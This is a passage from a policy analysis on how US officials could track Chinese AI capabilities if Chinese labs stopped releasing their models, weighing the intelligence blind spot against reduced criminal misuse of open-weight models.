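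If China limited its models to domestic users, an intelligence agency would need accounts inside the country. It could probably get some, but its questions would have to look like ordinary work. If companies kept their best models internal, only insiders, intercepted messages and hacking could reveal much about them.

Officials would then have to guess from how far Chinese models have lagged in the past. Huxiu reports that CNAS estimates this lag at 3 to 12 months. On that estimate, a Chinese company would take until some time between July 2026 and April 2027 to match a model that an American company announced in April 2026. Testers can narrow this nine-month range to a date if the Chinese company publishes its model's weights, but otherwise officials might have to plan for July 2026.

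If the Chinese government had ordered every company to go silent at once, officials could infer little from the silence except that the companies had obeyed.

Other countries would also benefit, because criminals could no longer download the newest Chinese models and strip out their safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 had used a DeepSeek model. If Chinese labs kept their best models closed, there would probably be fewer attacks of this kind but a higher risk of surprise by the Chinese state. That might be a good trade for a government worried mainly about crime, but it would be a bad one for a government worried about a sudden military or intelligence advantage.

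The United States can prepare while the models are still public. Testers can record how each Chinese company's models have improved, which would make later fragments of evidence easier to interpret. Finding human sources often takes years, so an agency that waited for Beijing's decision before looking would start too late.
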